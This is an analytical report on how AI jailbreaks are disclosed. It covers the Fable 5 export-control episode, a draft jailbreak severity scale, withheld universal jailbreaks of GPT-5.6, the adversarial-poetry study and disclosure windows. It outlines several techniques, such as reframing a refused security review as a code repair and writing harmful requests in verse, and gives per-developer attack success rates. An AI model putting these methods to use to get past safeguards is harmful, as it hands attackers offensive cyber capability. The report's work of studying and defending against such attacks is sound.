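Amazon refused to discuss what it had told the government. The method became public through people defending the model. In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Willison quoted this at 9:01 p.m., when he could still use Fable 5, so the outline of the method was public for about an hour while the model was still running.

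Anthropic privately showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, and asked for her opinion. She described the report in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* and wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. According to her, the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems but complied when asked to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

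Kahn reported her description on 15 June. By then the public knew that the weakness existed and what wording triggered it, even though the report had not come out. A competent stranger could have repeated the request, though perhaps not the manual work that followed. In CERT/CC's terms, public awareness came on 12 June, and the exploit was arguably public by 15 June.

Describing the method publicly probably did little harm. Fable 5 was offline when Moussouris's account appeared, and Anthropic had a new safeguard in place before it came back. The export order gave better protection than most embargoes do, because nobody could use the method on Fable 5 for more than two weeks. Anthropic and Moussouris also believed the method was harmless, and describing it was the easiest way to make that case. If they had been wrong, they would have given attackers a useful method.

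Sharing the report with an outside expert may also have caused political problems. Kahn cites an unnamed source who told Axios that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement may have made matters worse.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Sacks set out the case against Anthropic on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's cyber capabilities. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. He also said that the government had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. He considered any bypass that let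 people operate a cyberweapon to be serious.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident", and that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or paused access. An official said the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set.

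Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, many weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight models Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned exploit code and had described only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities".

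These tests are good evidence of what Amazon's researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of what someone else might have obtained by using the same technique on harder code, which is presumably what worried the officials. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it was testing its own product. Moussouris reached a similar conclusion after Anthropic chose her to review the report. In an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quoted, she said Anthropic was not paying her. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, but she said her colleagues had not read the report.

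The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason. Tom's Hardware, citing Semafor, reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic told Semafor that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, wrote that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If these reports are right, Amazon's finding gave officials an occasion to take a step some of them already wanted.

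### The new classifier and its false alarms

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the department that issued the order, tested both the old and the new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong.

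If the classifier blocked exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, there would be about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that at least one of a hundred attempts would get through. The 99% figure also applies only to the technique Amazon described, so, as with Perplexity's fixes for Comet, it gives little information about variations.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes this happening when its writer used Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks.

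Anthropic causes some false alarms on purpose. It sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and benign uses, and its classifiers block a large fraction of the low-risk ones as a "safety margin", which it made larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It lists finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as low-risk, and fixing simple or known vulnerabilities as benign. Amazon's researchers therefore got a low-risk result from a request that looked benign, which makes their technique hard to block without also blocking people who only want their code repaired.

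Moussouris had predicted this in June, when she wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defenders. She argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the new classifier had proved her right and that other US developers were now under pressure to adopt equally sensitive safeguards. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported a related fear that developers would remove abilities defenders already rely on. Sacks was right that Anthropic could block the jailbreak, but it took more than two weeks rather than the 90 minutes in the ultimatum.

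Officials had been demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, Herrera and Nolan wrote, citing press accounts. Resilient Cyber reports that in the same month Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, proved that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every adversarial prompt. A government that wants to act on jailbreaks therefore needs a way to decide which are serious.

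### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic began drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It gave an outline on 30 June and published a fuller draft within days. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0 if it adds nothing | 4 if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
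| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | 0 if it works on only one vulnerability | High if it works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Low if it needs skilled prompting and many retries | High if it works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Full score if it is public or very easy to find |

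A jailbreak scores high on capability gain if its output helps even experts in cyberattacks, and high on ease of weaponisation if using it takes little skill with language models. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain because an attacker needs expert knowledge to pick out the parts that work.

The scorer adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five bands: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each band is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, so adding points is roughly equivalent to multiplying risks. A technique that is both powerful and easy to obtain therefore ranks far above one that is only powerful. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is.

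The total sets a floor. Scorers may raise the band if they think the sum understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The jailbreak has produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no way to block the jailbreak soon.
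- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with other unfixed findings.

Based on Anthropic's own test results, Amazon's technique should score at or near zero for capability gain, which would probably make it CJS-0. The officials who issued the order would presumably have scored it much higher. Using the scale would have pinpointed the disagreement but not resolved it, because the two sides disagreed about how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do.

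### Discoverability and publication

The CVE Program and CERT/CC ask whether information about a vulnerability has become public. The discoverability axis measures how easily an attacker could get the technique, whether or not anyone has published it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes three levels: the technique is already public, testers can find it with standard effort, or it requires specialist work and confidential reporting. Anthropic gives the full score to a technique "so easy to find that it might as well be public".

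This is a reasonable way to treat rediscovery. Other people had found Nasr and colleagues' ChatGPT prompt before OpenAI received the draft, so the researchers could not have kept it secret by staying silent.

The draft is unclear about how to score a technique that is both easy to find and confidential. It gives a full score if the technique is easy to find, but zero if finding it takes specialist skill "and/or" a trusted reporter has kept it private. Before 12 June, Amazon's technique seems to have been both easy to find and confidential. The higher score makes more sense, because Amazon's silence could not stop anyone else from asking Fable 5 to repair code.

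Publication matters most when a jailbreak is hard to find. Suppose a finder spends three months developing a prompt that makes Fable 5 write expert-level exploits for many types of vulnerability, usually on the first try. The finder reports it confidentially to Anthropic, then posts it online before Anthropic has blocked it.

| Axis | Confidential report | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 4 |
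| Breadth | High | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | High | High |
| Discoverability | 0 | Full score |

Ease of weaponisation stays the same because Anthropic scores it as if the attacker already has the recipe. The total rises by the whole discoverability score. After publication, the jailbreak closely resembles one of Anthropic's examples of CJS-4, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. The confidential version has a lower total and could fall in a lower band, though Anthropic has discretion to raise it. By contrast, a jailbreak that any user could find in an afternoon should get the same score before and after publication.

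This could give finders a bad incentive. Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond, so a confidential report may get a slower response than the same jailbreak would after publication. A finder tired of waiting could raise the score by posting the prompt. Anthropic had already reversed a decision on Rehberger's Claude report after he published, although he had withheld the exact text of the attack.

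### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a jailbreak's score can change over time. Log4Shell was a critical flaw in Log4j, a component that much Java software uses to record events, and it became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find this flaw. Two versions take place in December 2021 and assume that no other tool could have found it, so the capability gain is large. In the third, a present-day model does the same thing, but every scanner now detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

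Publishing a jailbreak and publishing a software vulnerability it finds therefore have opposite effects on the score. Publishing the jailbreak increases its discoverability, while publishing the vulnerability reduces the jailbreak's capability gain once scanners can detect that vulnerability. A talk that revealed both could have both effects, although the capability gain would probably fall only after toolmakers had updated their scanners.

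A jailbreak's score for capability gain also depends on what other models can do. Moussouris expected many foreign and downloadable models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. If she is right, a jailbreak that scores 4 today could score much lower next year, even if nobody fixes it.

### Reporting a cyber jailbreak to Anthropic

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne for security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Its announcements mention no confidentiality agreement, whereas Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires every participant to sign one before joining. A finder who wants to report a jailbreak and later give a talk about it can therefore use the new programme more easily.

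The announcements set no separate rules on publication, so Anthropic's general terms presumably apply. Finders would then coordinate with Anthropic on when to publish. Even a demonstration that hid the prompt would need permission, because the bug bounty terms cover the existence of a vulnerability as well as its details.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, finders are "free to report similar vulnerabilities in other services" without waiting, and Anthropic promises never to try to restrict this. This is particularly useful for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models.

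Anthropic said it was setting up a team to monitor important submission channels around the clock. It promised to begin deploying preliminary defences against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. One example would be a jailbreak that attackers are already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. It gave no deadlines for less severe reports.

### Criticism of the scale

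Resilient Cyber compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. For years, organisations used CVSS scores to decide what to fix first, although the scores do not show whether attackers are exploiting a vulnerability or whether the affected system is exposed. CISA has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a method that gives more weight to circumstances.

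The CJS scale has a similar gap, because its jailbreak scores don't account for where the model is running. The same technique is much more dangerous against an agent that controls a company's servers than against a customer service chatbot. Developers can't know every customer's setup, so customers would have to adjust the scores themselves. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, just as most didn't with CVSS.

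Resilient Cyber also objects to letting AI companies own the scale that rates their products' failures. It would prefer the work to merge with an independent effort such as the AI Vulnerability Scoring System from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation. The writer discloses being a founding member of that project, along with people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Barton-Cooper and Gleave similarly complain that developers grade jailbreak reports in general themselves, using opaque criteria. Anthropic's draft partly addresses this by making the criteria public, but Anthropic still decides the score of any jailbreak submitted to it.

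Anthropic asked for criticism of the draft and said it expected the scale to change. In late November 2026, almost five months later, Anthropic was still calling the draft an early one.

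## Jailbreaks announced with the method withheld

On 9 July 2026, eight days after Fable 5 returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public and disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in it. Neither organisation published the prompts. Others have also announced jailbreaks without instructions for reproducing them, though some revealed much more about the technique.

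### Universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a long document about the model's risks and safeguards, covers AISI's results in one paragraph. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in each of several rounds of testing, often within hours, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response to the jailbreaks AISI reported. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, without seeming to make it worse at public tests of attack skills.

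OpenAI worries more about universal jailbreaks than narrow ones because it expects a serious cyberattack to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. A jailbreak that lasts through the whole task spares the attacker from finding a new one for each exchange, which would soon become too much work. Even a jailbreak that worked on 95% of exchanges, independently each time, would succeed on 100 in a row only about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰).

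The card does not describe AISI's technique or give the number of jailbreaks or their success rate. It does give a success rate for the best universal jailbreak that OpenAI found with its own automated search. Using that jailbreak, the model solved 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark with the safeguards running, and none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. OpenAI kept further details in an internal report, partly because they could help attackers.

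An attacker can still learn something from the card. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology content but only 80.6% of the cybersecurity content, which suggests that cybersecurity is the easier target. A February 2026 post on AISI's blog also introduces an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Nothing published links that technique to the GPT-5.6 findings, but anyone trying to guess the withheld method could start there.

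"Within hours" is not a good estimate of how long an ordinary attacker would need, because AISI had information that attackers would lack. It could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and it saw immediately whether a classifier had flagged an attempt. Attackers could, however, spend much longer on the problem.

OpenAI wrote that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks AISI reported. It made a stronger claim about the findings of four private testing companies, all of which it said it had mitigated before launch. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. OpenAI may have blocked the examples it received without removing the underlying weakness, as with Zou and colleagues' strings in 2023.

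AISI's blog lists no separate post on GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, so the main public account of AISI's findings comes from OpenAI. The GPT-5.6 card does not say whether AISI confirmed the final fixes. AISI had been more open about the previous model, GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported that AISI announced a universal jailbreak of that model that had taken six hours to find, and that AISI had been unable to verify OpenAI's fix.

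Kahn (2026), in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6*, judged the jailbreaks at least as severe as those that led to the export controls on Fable 5. *Policy Pulse* called them arguably worse because they were universal and allowed "autonomous exploit conduct". That phrase implies slightly more autonomy than OpenAI reports in the card, which says GPT-5.6 could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. But AISI's jailbreaks appear broader than Amazon's request to repair code.

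The US government nevertheless treated the two models very differently. It had cleared GPT-5.6 for wider release on 8 July, the day before the card came out. OpenAI's 3 August update to the card still described the GPT-5.6 models as broadly available. One possible reason for the difference is that AISI tested GPT-5.6 before its public launch, so OpenAI could respond first, whereas officials heard about Amazon's jailbreak when Fable 5 was already in use. It is unclear whether the officials who cleared GPT-5.6 had seen AISI's results.

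### Pliny's announcement of 24 July

About two weeks later, on 24 July, Pliny the Liberator reportedly announced a technique that worked on all the leading models. He reportedly withheld it partly because he feared further bans on models. A search found neither the original post nor any later release of the technique, so both the claim and his reasons are unconfirmed.

The fear would have been understandable, because anyone who wanted to keep using these models had reason to expect more government involvement. Fable 5 had been offline for almost three weeks, and OpenAI had at first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *AISN #76*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter issue covering both episodes, reported that OpenAI was working with the government on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

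Withholding the method might not prevent a ban. The government acted against Fable 5 after a private report from Amazon, when the public knew nothing about the method. Officials who were worried enough could also act on an announcement alone, or demand the details from the finder. A technique that worked on every leading model might be safer to announce in this respect, because banning all of them would be harder than banning one.

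It also matters whether Pliny told the developers. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article in The Spokesman-Review, reports that some people hoard jailbreaks so that companies cannot block them first. If a finder announces a jailbreak but reports it to nobody, the developers are no closer to a fix than if the finder had hoarded it, and attackers know there is something to look for. Anthropic had disputed Pliny's claims about Fable 5 in June even though he had posted screenshots. Without the prompt or any outputs, nobody could begin to settle such a dispute.

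### The adversarial poetry study

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, November 2025) reported that chatbots often answer forbidden requests when the user writes them as verse. The researchers wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, covering weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI systems escaping human control, and sent each poem once to 25 models from nine developers. The models gave unsafe answers 62% of the time (310 of 500). Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 20 poems unsafely, and GPT-5 Nano answered none unsafely.

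The team then had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, turn 1,200 harmful requests from a standard benchmark into verse. This second experiment is better evidence that the verse itself was responsible, because the researchers also tested the same requests in prose:

| Developer | Unsafe answers to prose | Unsafe answers to verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
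| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% |

To limit misuse, the researchers published none of the harmful poems. They printed a harmless poem with the same structure, about baking a cake. They also described how they had converted the benchmark, and ranked both the models and the harmful topics by how often the attack succeeded. An attacker therefore had a technique, an example of the form and a list of the weakest targets.

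Most readers could probably try the attack with what was published, since the paper's title reveals the main idea and anyone can write a poem or ask a chatbot for one. The conversion experiment succeeded 43% of the time with no adjustments for individual requests, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need much literary skill. However, DeepSeek-R1 had five of the unpublished poems as examples of style. The paper doesn't report a test without them, which would have shown how much protection withholding the poems gave. In CERT/CC's terms, the paper made the weakness public, and arguably an exploit too.

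The Spokesman-Review revealed a little more by printing the opening of one harmful prompt and describing what the researchers had obtained with it. It also reported that they had tricked 31 systems, and quoted Bisconti as saying that poetry was "just one example" of how a change of style could get past safeguards. That remark gives both attackers and developers a wider range of styles to test.

The paper's account of its methods, results and limitations omits which of the nine developers the team warned and whether any replied. The omission matters most for the hosted models, because readers cannot tell whether their developers had any time to prepare.

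**Outsiders can repeat the idea but not the exact experiment.** *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) applied the technique in Portuguese within about a month. It cites a description in The Guardian of an attack open to any user "capable of writing simple verses". But tests with new Portuguese poems cannot confirm that the original 20 poems succeeded 62% of the time. Checking that figure requires the original poems and the models' answers.

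Readers can check whether the paper's figures agree with each other, and some don't. Bisconti and colleagues write in the abstract that verse raised the rate of unsafe answers by up to 18 times, but in the introduction they write that it was up to three times. Their figures for individual models support the larger number for one model, Qwen3-Max, and the average increase is about fivefold. They count 13 models that failed on more than 70% of the handmade poems, but their table shows 12. GPT-5 Nano gave no unsafe answers to the 20 handmade poems, which is weak evidence of safety because a model that failed on 14% of such poems would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 20 (0.86²⁰).

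The team's method for deciding which answers were unsafe raises a more serious question. Three language models voted on each answer, and all three were among the 25 models studied, so they sometimes judged their own answers. People checked a sample and largely agreed with the votes. An answer counted as unsafe if it went along with a harmful request, even if it contained nothing an attacker could use. The researchers acknowledge that such automated judges tend to overstate the number of unsafe answers, yet call their own rates a probable lower bound. Publishing some of the answers with the dangerous parts removed would have helped readers judge whether the rates were too high or too low.

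None of this casts doubt on the main finding, because the gap between prose and verse is too large for small errors to explain and the same judges scored both. The ranking of developers is more reliable than the exact percentages, and it is the part customers can use.

### 0DIN's one-sentence summaries

0DIN is a bounty programme that pays people to report weaknesses in AI models. Its *Public Disclosures* lists 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones, so about 11% are public. Each public entry has a one- or two-sentence summary and a severity rating. Paying customers can see reports hundreds of days early, and 0DIN says these are the same reports developers use to repair their systems.

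Ten of the summaries, all about jailbreaks that affect several models, show how much a sentence can reveal. Two name only broad tactics, such as impersonating someone in authority, which have been familiar for years and would save an attacker hardly any time. The other eight name something more specific, such as a document format, an unusual restriction on the model's language or a particular pretext for the request, and so would tell an attacker what to try first.

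The summaries omit the wording of the prompt, the order of its parts, and the number of attempts it took. A few years ago, working out the wording and order might have taken a patient person days. Attackers can now give much of that work to a model, as Chen and colleagues did when they had AI models rewrite failed prompt injections. Their experiment did not start from one-sentence summaries, but a similar search could start from a summary that names the right technique.

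Other public records can supply some of the details an announcement withholds. An entry in AVID (2026), a database of AI weaknesses, classifies the technique used in a jailbreak from 0DIN and lists more than a dozen affected models from at least six developers. A reader can combine that list with the summary to choose a method and a target.

0DIN rated all ten jailbreaks as low severity, and the developers may have blocked them long before the summaries appeared. If the ratings are right and the jailbreaks no longer worked, the summaries do little harm. Similar wording would be much riskier for a severe jailbreak that still worked. In that case, 0DIN could name the affected models, give the date of the report and leave out the technique.

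The hidden reports may not be secret either, depending largely on who can become a customer and what customers have to promise. If almost anyone could buy access to 0DIN's reports, price would be the main barrier to reading them.

0DIN has also announced jailbreaks without describing them. While Fable 5 was offline in June 2026, 0DIN wrote that it already had 11 working jailbreaks for the model and predicted that more would appear after Fable 5 returned. Without the methods, readers cannot tell whether any of the 11 would have met Anthropic's test for a real jailbreak. The number may well be right, but the announcement is closer to an advertisement than to a finding, because 0DIN sells access to its catalogue and benefits when people think the catalogue is full.

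### Whether to announce without the method

An announcement is most useful to people who can do something about it. Unlike the Claude users whom Rehberger warned, the potential victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack usually have no setting to change. Governments can ask the developer for evidence, and companies can choose a different model or restrict what theirs can reach. Other developers can test their own products if they know roughly what to test. *Policy Pulse* complained that AISI had privileged access to GPT-5.6 while CISA and most US defenders did not. For defenders without that access, even a short public notice is better than learning about the weakness from an attack.

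Attackers who already assume that a determined expert can break any model learn little from hearing that another jailbreak exists. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from around the time of GPT-5, Davies reported that his team at AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every leading model it tested, although developers had made them much harder to find. Attackers learned more from the announcement of the 2008 DNS flaw because few people had suspected that DNS had such a serious flaw.

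The danger comes mostly from the details included in the announcement. From "AISI broke the cyber safeguards within hours", a government learns a good deal about how strong the safeguards are, while an attacker learns very little about how to break them. "Poetry works" reveals the technique, and a success rate for each model helps an attacker choose a target. Finders often include such details to make their claims interesting or believable, so the pressure to prove a jailbreak makes them more likely to reveal how it works.

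The best response to that pressure is to have someone else check the claim privately. OpenAI confirmed AISI's findings in its system card, against its commercial interest, which makes them far more credible than Pliny's July claim or 0DIN's count of 11. If the developer disputes a jailbreak, an independent expert can read the report, as Moussouris did for Amazon's, preferably one the developer did not choose. A finder who wants credit later can publish a hash, a short code calculated from the prompt. Anyone who later sees the prompt can confirm that the finder had it when the hash was published, but not that it worked.

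Withholding the method also hinders defenders, because researchers cannot study a method they have never seen. A finder who waits for a complete fix before releasing it may wait forever. The Spokesman-Review reports that companies sometimes leave a loophole open when closing it would also block legitimate work. Google's Project Zero publishes early notices about ordinary software flaws on the understanding that the details will usually follow. Even if a jailbreak's full prompt is never safe to publish, a finder could release the success rates and a general explanation once the known versions have stopped working.

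Withholding the method from a public announcement is easiest to defend when the developer already has the full report and someone other than the finder has confirmed the result. The announcement can then focus on how serious the jailbreak is and how much effort it took. The disclosure of AISI's finding came close to this, although OpenAI could also have stated, without helping attackers, the number of jailbreaks and whether AISI had retested the fixes. The poetry study needed a different justification, because the researchers could hardly have explained their discovery without revealing the method.

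## How disclosure windows are set

A finder who holds back a method still has to decide when to release it. With ordinary software, most finders use a disclosure window, a fixed number of days between the report to the developer and publication. In November 2026 Google and Anthropic both announced much shorter windows for flaws they find in other people's software. They argued that AI had made it more likely that someone else would find the same flaw before the developer fixed it. Few organisations have set a window for flaws in AI models, where it is often unclear what would count as a finished fix.

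### Six policies compared

CERT/CC's long-standing default is to publish 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, which popularized the 90-day window, changed its rules on 13 November 2026. Its window will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Anthropic announced its own cut three days after Project Zero's change. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a window of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports sent on or after 1 January 2027.

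The Zero Day Initiative, owned by the security company Trend Micro, buys vulnerabilities from finders and passes them to developers. TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022) reported that the initiative generally allows 120 days. Unlike Google and Anthropic, OpenAI leaves the timing open by default in its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025). Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, set a 60-day limit in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of 27 August 2026.

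In the table, a dash means that the policy or its announcement gives no rule.

| Organisation | What the policy covers | Default window | Extensions | Delay between fix and details | If attackers are using the flaw or it is already public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Any product, including AI systems | 45 days | Case by case | – | Can publish earlier |
| Project Zero | Other companies' software, increasingly searched with AI | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | Rare, mainly for hardware | None | 7 days if exploited; may publish at once if others already have |
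| Zero Day Initiative | Software flaws bought from finders | 120 days | – | – | 30 days if an earlier fix failed and attacks on a critical flaw are likely |
| Anthropic | Flaws that Claude finds in other people's software | 90 days; from 1 January 2027, 30 if serious, otherwise 45 | 14 days if the developer is making progress | 45 days; 30 from January | 7 days if exploited, with 7 more on request; may shorten the delay if details are out |
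| OpenAI | Other people's software, searched by humans or AI | None | Not needed | – | May publish in the public interest |
| Transluce | AI systems | 60 days for security vulnerabilities | By agreement, if the developer is trying to fix it | – | – |

Only Transluce wrote its policy specifically for flaws in AI systems, although CERT/CC also accepts reports about them. Flaws that outsiders find in Anthropic's own products come under its Responsible Disclosure Policy, and the 30-day period does not apply to them.

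Finders also disagree about what to do when a fix fails. The Zero Day Initiative gives developers less time for a flaw that survived an earlier patch, allowing 30, 60 or 90 days depending on the danger. Its communications manager, Dustin Childs, told TechTarget that he wanted developers to "get it right the first time". Zenity instead gave Perplexity more time after its first fix for Comet failed. A shorter second window makes sense if the developer was careless, but it would not help when a fix for an AI assistant fails because nobody knows how to make a complete one, as can happen.

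### Notices before the window closes

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also told the public that a report exists, usually within about a week of sending it. Willis (2025) explained that a fix often goes first to another company, which then has to build it into its own product before users can install it. An early notice lets those companies and their customers know that a fix should be on the way.

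Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists only who received each report, the product, the date and the deadline. One entry records that Apple received a report about "macOS Frameworks" on 30 October 2026, with a 90-day deadline of 28 January 2027. Taken literally, CERT/CC's definition of public awareness would cover this entry, because outsiders now know that a vulnerability exists. But macOS Frameworks contains a huge amount of code, so an attacker learns much less from the entry than people learned from Kaminsky's DNS announcement.

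Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding on its disclosure dashboard. The hash doesn't show which product is affected, and Anthropic names the project and the type of bug only when the disclosure window closes. The dashboard had 7,349 of these hashes on 2 November 2026.

### How long to wait after a fix

Until November, Google Project Zero followed its *90+30 policy*. A developer had up to 90 days to produce a fix, and Project Zero then waited another 30 days so that people could install it. A developer who expected to finish within 104 days could also ask for a grace period. Project Zero has now dropped the 30-day wait and the grace period, and it publishes on a fixed day regardless of what the developer has done.

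The fixed 90-day window gives some developers more time and others less. Details of a flaw fixed on day 20 used to come out on day 50, and details of one fixed on day 80 came out on day 110. Both now come out on day 90. Project Zero had already tried a fixed 90-day window in 2020, according to Security Magazine's *Google announces Project Zero's full 90 day disclosure policy*. The bigger change will come when the window falls to 30 days.

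Project Zero dropped the extra month because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security analyst Himanshu Anand used a language model to turn patches for React, a popular web framework, into a working exploit in half an hour, which used to take experienced specialists days. Project Zero therefore thinks that holding back the details mostly gives users a false sense of safety.

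Anthropic still plans to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. A serious flaw patched on day 10 would be fully explained around day 40, while one with no patch could be public on day 30, so developers benefit from patching early. VulnCheck, a security company, noticed that in the previous version of the policy, Anthropic promised both to give details once a patch was out and to wait before giving them. Both promises remain in the new version. This most likely means that Anthropic will give an outline first and the full explanation later.

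For a hosted chatbot, the time users need to install a patch hardly matters, but a finder may still want to delay disclosure after the fix to test variations of the attack.

### An economic model of the deadline

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long to wait before disclosing a flaw. A public body sets this protected period, and the developer then decides when to release a patch. Patching faster costs the developer more, but patching slowly leaves users exposed to attackers who find the flaw on their own. The developer bears only part of the harm to users, so it tends to patch later than would be best for society. A deadline makes it more expensive for the developer to delay past that date, because attacks increase once the flaw is public.

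In a simplified example with invented costs, producing a fix in *t* days costs *k*/*t*, and users lose *ℓ* per day while the flaw is secret. The total cost is lowest when *t* = √(*k*/*ℓ*). If the developer pays for the fix but bears only a quarter of users' losses, its own costs are lowest at 2√(*k*/*ℓ*), so it takes 90 days when 45 would minimize the total cost.

Now suppose the finder will publish on day 45. Working another day beyond that would save the developer *ℓ* in development costs, but would cost it a quarter of users' daily losses after publication. If publication at least quadruples those losses, the developer gains nothing by waiting and finishes on day 45. If publication barely increases them, the deadline has much less effect.

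Arora and colleagues also found that more time does not always produce a better patch. When some users can protect themselves without a patch, the public body has reason to shorten the protected period, although this can leave the others worse off. That reasoning applies to Rehberger's finding about Claude but not to a weapons jailbreak.

The model also helps explain the November 2026 cuts. In its announcement to Help Net Security's readers, Anthropic said the old policies had assumed that fixes "moved at human speed" and that rediscovery was unlikely. In the example, more rediscovery raises *ℓ* and faster fixing lowers *k*. If *ℓ* quadruples, the best time falls from 45 days to about 22. If *k* also falls to a quarter of its value, the best time falls to about 11 days.

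Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether serious flaws should have shorter windows. Project Zero argues that severity affects the harm to users but not the chance that attackers find a flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. That is true, but the daily loss depends on both, so the model supports Anthropic's shorter window for serious flaws. Project Zero has better practical reasons for a single window. It tries to report only serious flaws anyway, and it now finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate about each one.

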